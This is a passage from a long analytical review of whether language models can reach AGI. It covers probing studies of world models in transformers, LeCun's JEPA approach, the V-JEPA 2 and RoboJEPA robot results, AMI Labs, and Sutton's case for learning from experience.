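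These facts support the claim that current AI lacks the physical competence of a child or a cat. They don't by themselves show that language models can't become AGI, because AGI doesn't require a body. A system could do accounts without being able to pick up a cup. LeCun also has to show that cognitive work depends on the same understanding that robots lack. Some of it surely does, but researchers can test that understanding with questions, drawings and simulations, without waiting for better robots, which also need better hands, sensors and batteries.

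The comparison with learner drivers is also less direct than it looks. One user replied that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, or roughly 90,000 waking hours. Another pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. The learner does not meet the level-5 standard after 20 hours either, since few beginners can cope with an icy mountain road at night. LeCun still has a point about learning efficiency, because language models have also had a great deal of general training, and nobody can turn one into a competent driver with 20 hours of practice. If they are equally slow to learn an unfamiliar office job, they would be weaker candidates for AGI.

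It is also unclear how far the failures of cars and robots are evidence against language models. Tesla trains its driving networks mainly on video from its cars, so if those networks fall short, that is evidence against training on video at least as much as against training on text. It could even make the broad claim, which LeCun accepts, less likely. LeCun would presumably answer that these networks imitate drivers and do not learn to predict the consequences of actions. But that criticism of the training method would apply whether or not the network had first learned from text.

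Robot policies that start from a language model provide more relevant evidence. In the interview that 鉅亨網 summarises, LeCun said that this approach had basically failed because each new task needs a large and expensive set of demonstrations. The article also cites VLATest, a 2025 study of seven such models, which found that changing the lighting or camera angle could sharply reduce the success rate. This is good evidence that the models tested had not learned a robust understanding of the scenes. It is too early to conclude from seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, that the whole approach has failed. A policy can also fail because it controls movement poorly, even when the language model inside it understands the scene.

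## Whether language models already contain models of the world

LeCun's argument about planning depends on the premise that predicting text doesn't teach a network how actions change the world. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), goes further and says that large language models generally lack persistent representations of the state of the world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, by Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), accepts that language models contain some structure of this kind, but argues that nothing in next-token prediction forces it to be consistent.

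These claims are hard to test because "world model" can mean several things. It helps to separate three grades, here with a story in which Ana puts a cup in the cupboard and Ben later moves it to the sink:

- **State tracking.** The network has internal variables that follow the situation. Somewhere in its activity, the cup's location changes from the cupboard to the sink.
- **A consistent map.** The variables fit together well enough to survive unusual questions. The network gives compatible answers even if Ben moves the cup five times before leaving it in the sink.
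- **A simulator.** The network predicts the results of possible actions accurately enough to choose among them. It can work out that turning on the tap won't fill a cup that is upside down.

A critic can be right that language models are poor simulators and wrong that they track no state.

### Reading a network's internal activity

Researchers use probes to look for state tracking. At each point in its calculation, a network's activity is a list of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact about the situation from those numbers. Because the probe is trained on correct answers, its success shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it. So researchers also alter the activity until the probe reads a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

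The best-known example is a study of the board game Othello, in which each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, not the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on normal games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

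They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To change one square, they used gradient descent on the activity instead of the parameters:

$$x' = x - \alpha \nabla_x L(p(x), B')$$

Here x is the activity, p(x) is the probe's reading of it, B′ is the board with one square changed, L is the probe's error and α is the step size. After the edit, the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was probably not just recalling familiar positions.

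Probes can also miss information that a network contains. The simplest kind, which only takes weighted sums of the network's activity, never got below a 20% error rate in this study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, and that a simple probe works when it is trained to detect those labels.

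A network trained to predict the next token can therefore learn to track state. The Othello network is not an ordinary language model, but Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that probes of real language models have found the states of objects, spatial relations and some simple physical regularities. The survey's claim that language models lack "persistent" world states is too strong, unless "persistent" means something more demanding than these studies tested.

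### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can track a state most of the time without having a consistent map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with taxi routes in Manhattan. Transformers learned to predict the next direction in examples that each gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

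However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore tested the network on pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after both routes, and would score 1 on this same-place test. In a separate test, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

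| Training routes | Same-place score | Valid trips, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The shortest-route network handled detours worse than its figures suggest. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns, 66% of trips stayed valid, but its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly 68% of trips would have had no detour. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined nearly every trip in which one occurred.

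Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the routes produced by the random-walk network, the most robust of the three. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much more accurate map, so random errors can't explain these flaws.

### A faithful map that the network uses badly

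Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that the random-walk network contained a good map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity to move the taxi to a different intersection. The network then chose the right move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit.

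Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in the same 1,600 numbers. When the signal for the true position becomes weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test behind the strange map. The researchers also checked 146 pairs of routes from the same-place test and could read the correct shared intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed.

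This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Artificially strengthening the position signal raised success on the detour test only from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. The explanation also doesn't work for the network trained on shortest routes, where only 12.7% of intersections met the standard for readability. That network gave the most impressive directions but had the worst map, presumably because the shortest routes include few of the connections between streets.

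The training data mattered more than the other changes they tried. A random-walk network less than a quarter as wide scored 77.5% on detours, better than the large one. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state, an idea close to LeCun's, made the streets easier to read from its activity but raised detour success only to 78.5%.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa's group also tested whether accurate prediction leads a network to the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Kepler could predict orbits too, by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's law also gives the force between a planet and its sun:

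$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions for other cases. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. One used the cosine of a cosine of a mass and left out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so the network's failure was not due to a lack of data.

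Part of the problem was that the researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this only roughly. They trained new networks on a simplified version of the task, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the inputs. When a network was given 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it was given only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly.

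The network with the longer context, which fitted ellipses, also predicted the orbits better. Prediction was its only task, so training did not favor Newton's law. (Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they haven't shown that the other network would use the force on a new task.) Language models have an advantage because their training text states Newton's law and also applies it to tides, rockets and falling apples, where ellipses are little help.

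A model that has learned the law from text may still fail to use it. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments, then asked for the remaining values. Most results were poor. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models first had to recognise the problem, and all three are now more than a year old. The test is weak evidence about current models, but it is a fair example of an unusual question.

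### Maps and puzzles at larger scale

The taxi and orbit networks were tiny by current standards, but frontier models still showed similar failures in 2024. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about how three people sit in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-place test.

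Navigation has improved a lot since then. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) gave models complete maps drawn in text and asked for a valid route around the obstacles. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on at least 80% of the easy maps and on none of the harder ones, while GPT-5 succeeded on all of them. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models saw only part of the map and couldn't use tools. Only models with extra training in reasoning navigated well.

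Results vary more when a model has to build the map itself. In *Thinking on Maps* (2025), agents explored an area and then answered questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 79% correctly, but GPT-5.2, a newer model, was generally below 50%. A model's general ability evidently doesn't determine how well it does at this task.

None of these navigation studies repeats the taxi experiment. The taxi networks had to learn Manhattan from routes and store it in their parameters, whereas GPT-5 was given the whole map. A reasoning model can also write down its position after every move instead of tracking it internally. This would help with the kind of failure that Beckmann and colleagues found, and the narrow claim allows models to do it. The old failures have become rarer on small, explicit maps, but it is still uncertain how consistently a frontier model represents things it has only read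 about. A next-token predictor can learn a consistent map, but neither accurate prediction nor greater size guarantees that it will.

### Language models as simulators

A program can use a language model as a simulator by giving it a description of the situation and a proposed action, and having it predict the next situation. *From Word to World* (2025) does this for text environments, where the model also outputs whether the task has succeeded or ended. Earlier studies mostly checked one step at a time, which doesn't show whether the predictions stay consistent over a long plan.

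Language models were unreliable at simulating environments in 2024 without special training, according to work that *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reviews. Later studies found that further training, which the narrow claim allows, makes their simulations substantially more accurate, although the gain depends on how complex the environment is and how much of its possible behaviour the training covers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* applies this approach to software, where the model predicts what a terminal or an app will display.

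Planning requires a very accurate simulator, because a planner that searches for the best predicted result will also find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a planner considers 100 plans, and only two would work. The simulator correctly predicts that both will succeed, but it also predicts success for 5% of the bad plans, or about five. A plan picked at random from those predicted to succeed has only about a 29% chance of working, even though the simulator was right about 95 of the 100 plans. If the simulator were wrong about only 1% of the bad plans, the chance would rise to about 67%. But a simulator can leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of plan. Zidan and colleagues describe MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman performance in several difficult domains by predicting only the quantities that mattered for planning.

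Alaswad and colleagues compared planning with and without an explicit simulator. They invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in ordinary language, and converted the rules into a program that calculates each next state. RL agents trained with this program won about 79% of games, while language models working from the text won about 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state. But the RL agents had practised the game, so the gap reflects practice as well as the lack of a simulator. A language model that writes code could presumably convert the rules itself and use the program to do most of the state tracking.

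There is decent evidence that language models can learn to simulate software and text games, at least over short stretches. There is much less evidence that they can use these simulations to plan as well as skilled people do over many steps in an unfamiliar environment.

### Which grade the narrow claim needs

The narrow claim requires a simulator, because much cognitive work involves choosing among options that nobody can try out first, such as bridge designs. State tracking alone isn't enough for this. The claim doesn't require a perfectly consistent map, since skilled people don't have one either. An experienced taxi driver may be badly wrong about the distance between two streets and still find a way around a closed road. The two taxi networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes didn't meet even this lower standard, because they failed when given a few detours. The one trained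 on random walks did well unless the researchers replaced most of its turns.

The simulator can also be a program that the language model writes, rather than something it learned in pretraining. If a language model writes code to calculate how a bridge bends under load and uses the results to choose a design, it is still the core of the system. This gives language models an advantage where people already know the rules well enough to write them as code. The model can't write such a program to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment or a competitor to a price cut, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how bodies and people behave.

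## World models trained on video and action

When nobody can write down the rules, a system has to learn them from data, but the data doesn't have to be text. A neural network can learn how scenes change by training on video, and how actions change them by training on recordings of robots. LeCun, who designed JEPA for this kind of training, thinks general AI needs it because text leaves out too much about the physical world.

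### How a JEPA learns

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta built for video. Suppose a clip shows a hand pushing a cup across a table. The training program hides some patches of the clip, including those that show where the cup ends up, and then goes through four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called their representation.
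2. A second encoder turns the whole clip into representations. Those of the hidden patches are the targets.
3. A predictor network uses the representation of the visible patches to predict the targets.
4. The program measures the distance between prediction and target, and gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\left\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\|_1$$

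Here x is the visible part, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ_y marks the positions of the hidden patches. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so a prediction of (0.3, 0.5) for a target of (0.2, 0.9) has an error of 0.5. The symbols sg and θ̄ stand for two safeguards explained below. *V-JEPA 2* builds on an earlier model, V-JEPA. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) reports that V-JEPA learned to recognise actions and objects when trained only to predict representations.

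The network doesn't have to generate an image of the cup. If the encoder leaves out the grain of the wooden table, the predictor doesn't have to predict it. LeCun sees this as the main advantage over generating video, but the method can also discard things that matter. Suppose the encoder represents LeCun's bottle falling left as −1 and falling right as 1, with equal chances. Any single prediction between them has an expected absolute error of 1. If the encoder ignored the direction, the error would be lower, but a person trying to catch the bottle needs to know which way it will fall.

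LeCun's 2022 design includes an extra variable for such alternatives, but the JEPA robot planners described below make a single prediction. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a version that predicts a range of possible futures, but researchers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

### Collapse and how to prevent it

With this training method, a network can make perfect predictions without learning anything. If the encoders output the same numbers for every clip, a predictor that always outputs those numbers is never wrong. Researchers call this complete collapse. In a milder form, the representations differ from clip to clip but use only a few of the available dimensions. A language model can't get a perfect score this way, because the text determines the correct next token. Networks that learn by reconstructing their input have a similar protection,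 as Balestriero and LeCun (2025) explain in *LeJEPA*, because a network can't rebuild a picture from a representation that is the same for every picture.

V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against collapse. The stop-gradient, sg in the formula, makes gradient descent treat the target as fixed and move only the prediction. The second encoder's parameters, θ̄, are a moving average of the first encoder's, so the targets change slowly. These safeguards make collapse unlikely but don't rule it out, because a constant output would still have an error of zero. Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for such remedies to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

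LeJEPA adds an explicit penalty instead. Balestriero and LeCun prove, under certain conditions, that when nobody knows what tasks a network will later perform, its representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and checks each projection against a bell curve. For one direction it is

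$$N\int \left|\hat\varphi(t) - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt$$

N is the number of examples in the batch, and φ̂ is a function that summarises how their projected values are distributed. For a perfect bell curve, φ̂(t) equals e^(−t²/2). If all 128 examples in a batch have collapsed to zero, φ̂ is 1 everywhere and the penalty is about 52. A batch of any size drawn from the right distribution gets about 1 on average. The full loss is then

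$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

where λ, the only setting that balances the two terms, has a recommended value of 0.05. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a simple classifier that used LeJEPA's representations was right 79% of the time. Training also remained stable in a network with 1.8 billion parameters. These are good results for a method that takes about 50 lines of code, but recognising photographs is not planning.

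The theory behind LeJEPA is already in dispute. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg doesn't reach its target, an isotropic Gaussian, in practice and that this target is too strict. It requires the length of a representation to be independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction term ties the two together. Their penalty constrains length and direction separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. An explicit penalty for collapse still looks like a good idea, but its best form is unsettled.

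### From prediction to action

After its video training, V-JEPA 2 could predict missing parts of a clip but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters while keeping the encoder frozen. Freezing the encoder also removes the risk of collapse at this stage. They used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included successes and failures but had no labels for the task or the outcome. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next representation from the current one and an action.

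To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions

$$a^{*}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left\| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

z_k represents what the camera sees now, s_k is the position of the arm, z_g represents the goal picture, and T is the number of steps to plan. The planner draws hundreds of random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action, then takes a new picture and plans again, which limits how much errors compound.

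### The 2025 robot tests

Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than 1 million hours of internet video and 1 million images. They tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and, in the second laboratory only, with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. They trained Octo and Cosmos further on the collection from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of robot recordings came.

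| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | Not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | Not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
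| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because the robots, tasks and goal pictures were the same. V-JEPA 2-AC clearly did better overall, but it tied with Cosmos on grasping the box, with two successes each in ten trials, contrary to the paper's claim that it did better on every skill. The figures are also a little odd, because the robot succeeded more often at placing objects than at grasping them in a separate test, even though placing an object requires grasping it first. With ten trials per task, chance may explain part of this.

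The planner needed a lot of help from the researchers. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program moved from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. The model couldn't always infer from the camera image which way an action would move the arm, so they tried camera positions by hand until one worked. They also report that predictions get worse over longer sequences while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With only ten options per step, the 18 steps they allowed for picking and placing would give 10¹⁸ sequences.

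### Generating the future in full

Cosmos is one of several systems that learn to generate the future as images. Another, DeepMind's Genie, generates scenes in which a person or an agent can act. The Dreamer agents are a partial exception because they predict the future in compact internal states, but their training requires those states to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw. A Dreamer agent is then trained by RL on the predicted sequences. Zidan and colleagues describe how the series progressed from simple control tasks to a wide range of domains with one general algorithm. Researchers have also used Dreamer to teach physical robots to walk and handle objects. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, which needs a goal image but no reward, Dreamer learns from rewards.

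Generating pictures makes planning slow. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* describes this as a 15-fold advantage, which understates the difference because V-JEPA 2-AC also considered ten times as many possible actions. Cosmos needed about 0.3 seconds per possible action and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002, a ratio of 150. Faster generators would reduce the gap. Assran and colleagues also think they were the first to report trying to control a robot with Cosmos, so Cosmos's developers could probably have got better results from it.

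Generated pictures have the advantage that people can look at them. When Meta's researchers wanted to see what a later JEPA was predicting, they had to train a separate generator to turn its representations back into video. Genie can also supply new environments for other agents to practise in, which JEPA doesn't attempt. Nobody seems to have tested Genie or Dreamer against a large JEPA on the same robot tasks, so the comparison with Cosmos is weak evidence about generative world models in general.

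### Scaling a JEPA

In October 2026, Meta published the strongest evidence so far that this approach improves with scale. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, using a frozen encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the video model. The data came to 6,692 hours of recorded action, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They measured how far the predicted representations were from the real ones over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes, and fitted the formula

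$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

C is the computing used in training, E is again the floor, and A, α and γ are constants. The exponent changes with C, whereas in an ordinary power law it is fixed. A fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.0006 on real robot data, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. World models can therefore have scaling laws much like those of language models, and forecasters can extrapolate them in the same way.

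The extrapolation is not very encouraging, though, because the largest run is already within roughly 3% of the floor, E, using the constants for real robot data. Ten times more computing would hardly reduce the error. Zholus and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of varied robot data. The 6,692 hours they used are less than half the time a child is awake in its first four years, and much of the data shows robot arms moving things around on tables. The encoder had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary video, but video without recorded actions doesn't show what a particular command will do.

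In simulated kitchens, different abilities appeared at different scales of training. Learning to move the hand to a position took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to move it while holding an object about 3 × 10²⁰, to get around an obstacle about 10²¹, and to push an object toward a target about 10²². The largest training run used 9.5 × 10²², about a sixth of Chinchilla's total.

More computing alone wasn't enough. In the obstacle task, a predictor with 300 million parameters at first did better than one with a billion. The larger models did reliably better only after the researchers changed the last stage of training, using sharper video and making the networks predict ten steps ahead instead of two from their own outputs. This change also lowered the floor, E, so E reflects the training method and data rather than a limit on what any JEPA could learn.

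Given a single picture of the final result, the 8-billion-parameter model controlling a real robot grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. Its pick-and-place rate is much lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's 65–80%. The tests differed, but the intermediate pictures provided in the 2025 tests probably removed much of the need for planning. RoboJEPA also needs several seconds and multiple processors to plan a movement of several steps, which is too slow to catch a falling bottle.

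Better designs may help more than size. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around the objects in a scene. In tests with a robot arm in an environment called REALM, its overall success rate was 86.1%, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. On the placing tasks, Slot-JEPA's rate was 76.7% and V-JEPA 2.1's was zero. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a JEPA's encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, whereas RoboJEPA avoids this joint training by freezing its encoder.

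### Robot policies built on language models

For the narrow claim, the most relevant comparison is with a robot policy built on a language model that can process images. Octo is a poor stand-in because it isn't built on a large language model. Zholus and colleagues also ran two policies that are built on such models, π0-FAST and π0.5, on their real robot.

| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick up and place |
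|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The policies did best on the hardest task and worst on the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suggest this is because the policies' robot training data consists mostly of picking and placing and rarely includes words such as "lift". If so, this is a fair criticism of how these policies learn. The text used to train the language model inside π0.5 must have included "lift" many times, yet that didn't help the policy move the arm. RoboJEPA depended less on familiar tasks because its planner only has to compare predicted results with a picture.

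But Zholus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like-for-like. A picture shows exactly where the object should end up, while an instruction leaves the robot to work that out. The policies had also received extra training on one collection of robot data, whereas RoboJEPA learned from a mixture that included it. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same data and the same form of goal.

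Predicting what people will do next allows a cleaner comparison. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on kitchen videos that stop one second before the next action. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, a 2024 system built on a language model. A V-JEPA 2 encoder with 300 million parameters, far fewer than PlausiVL's 8 billion, still reached 32.7%. This supports LeCun's view that predicting video teaches some things about physical events better than predicting text. But accuracy fell when the model had to predict more than one second ahead.

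The two approaches can also work together. Zholus and colleagues cite τ0-VLA, a 2026 system in which a policy proposes the next part of a task and a world model scores the proposals. The core test might also be inconclusive for a system like this.

### What AMI Labs has announced and released

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue this research at AMI Labs. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The company's own description, which Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces, closely follows the reasoning behind JEPA.

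AMI has announced more plans than results. The News International reports that it intends to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers, and eventually to build a "universal world model", for which LeCun has given no date. Nabla, a health technology company, will get first access to AMI's technology. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warns that AMI is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months. The article also reports that AMI plans to release open-source code.

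There was still no sign of a public AMI model by November 2026. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a September TechCrunch report, names AMI as a leading example of secrecy in the field. AMI may have good unpublished results, and it has experienced people, including Michael Rabbat, who helped lead the V-JEPA 2 research, but for now anyone assessing LeCun's approach has to rely mostly on work from universities and Meta, his former employer.

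### Whether success would count as continuity

A JEPA that led to AGI would easily fit the broad claim. Balestriero and LeCun describe the central challenge in AI research as finding the right network design and training objective, so that gradient descent can learn a useful system. RoboJEPA is a transformer, and most of its components would be familiar to an engineer who builds language models, including its position encoding, its caching of earlier calculations, and its optimiser. The biggest difference is that it outputs a predicted representation instead of probabilities for the next token.

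When LeCun announced the company, he called its goal "the next big revolution in AI" (Fortune, 2025), but he also presented it as a continuation of research he had pursued for years at Meta and New York University. Both descriptions can be right, because replacing language pretraining would be a revolution for companies that have invested in it and would refute the narrow claim, but it would leave most of the underlying method in place.

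It is harder to say whether the result would also be prosaic, meaning that it needed no new idea about intelligence. Better robot data, larger predictors and a more reliable penalty for collapse would all be ordinary engineering. But much cognitive work has goals that a picture can't specify. A photograph can show where a cup should stand, but not what would make a contract fair or a proof correct. A planner that compares sequences of small movements also can't plan a year of research unless it can work with much larger steps, such as "run the experiment". LeCun's 2022 design includes planning at several levels of detail, though the robot systems tested so far plan only short sequences of movements. If engineers can solve these problems by training JEPAs on longer stretches of time, the word "revolution" is an exaggeration. If they first have to discover how a system can choose its own steps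 and goals, LeCun would be right to ask for a new paradigm, and the broad claim could still be true.

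## Learning from experience and after deployment

LeCun wants to change what a network predicts, but RoboJEPA, like a language model, stops learning when its training ends. Other critics consider this a major obstacle to AGI. They would object to language models even if the training text described the physical world perfectly, because people learn by acting and keep learning throughout their lives.

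### Sample efficiency and forgetting

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Someone who reads or hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 146 million words. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is very roughly a trillion words, about 7,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair because the person also learns from everything she sees and does, and because Chinchilla learned something about far more subjects than anyone could study. A trained model can also be very sample efficient for a short time, as when it sees three examples of a new format in its prompt and usually follows that format.

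Continual learning, or lasting learning after release, is a separate ability from learning from a few examples. A model that picks up a format from three examples loses it when the conversation ends. Even if developers retrained a model every night, it might still need thousands of examples to learn each new thing.

Retraining is harder than it sounds, because a network uses the same parameters for everything it knows, and training it on something new can damage the rest. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A toy model with two parameters shows how it happens. Its output is

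$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and both parameters, w₁ and w₂, start at 1. An old example has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 2, which the model gets right. A new example has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 3, but the model outputs 1. Gradient descent on the new example raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. The model now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Setting w₂ to −1 as well would have made both right, but the new example gives no reason to do that.

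Mixing old examples into the new training data fixes the problem in the toy model, and developers often do the same with real models. Pretraining largely avoids the problem because it mixes all kinds of text together. But experience on a job comes in sequence, perhaps a month of invoices and then a month of complaints, and retraining on everything the model had learned before would take a lot of computation at each update.

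### What the Bitter Lesson favours

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL, is the best-known of these critics, although many supporters of language models cite him as an ally. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use increasing amounts of computing power had beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. He argued that building in such knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back.

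In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

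Language models fit most of this. Nobody writes the rules of grammar into a transformer, and it improves with more computing. But its training text is full of things that people have already discovered, and the supply of such text is limited. Patel raised the question in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, and Sutton answered that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them.

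Sutton's own examples make that forecast less certain. The winning speech recognisers learned from recordings of people, and vision networks learned largely from photographs that people had labelled, so methods that learned from human data could still win. Go supports him better, since AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, was stronger than AlphaGo, which started from human games. But a Go program can practise in a perfect simulation of the game, which nobody has for a task like running a hospital.

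Patel asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that it could in principle, but said that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to more scalable methods. He also called the Bitter Lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not apply to the next. The Bitter Lesson therefore favours language models over systems with hand-coded knowledge. It counts against language models only if a system that learns from experience can become as broad without starting from text.

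### Experience as the main source of data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that earlier RL agents mastered simulated games with a clear score but not open-ended problems. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, one of those agents. Training on human text then supplied the breadth the agents lacked. Silver and Sutton propose to regain the agents' ability to discover things for themselves without losing that breadth.

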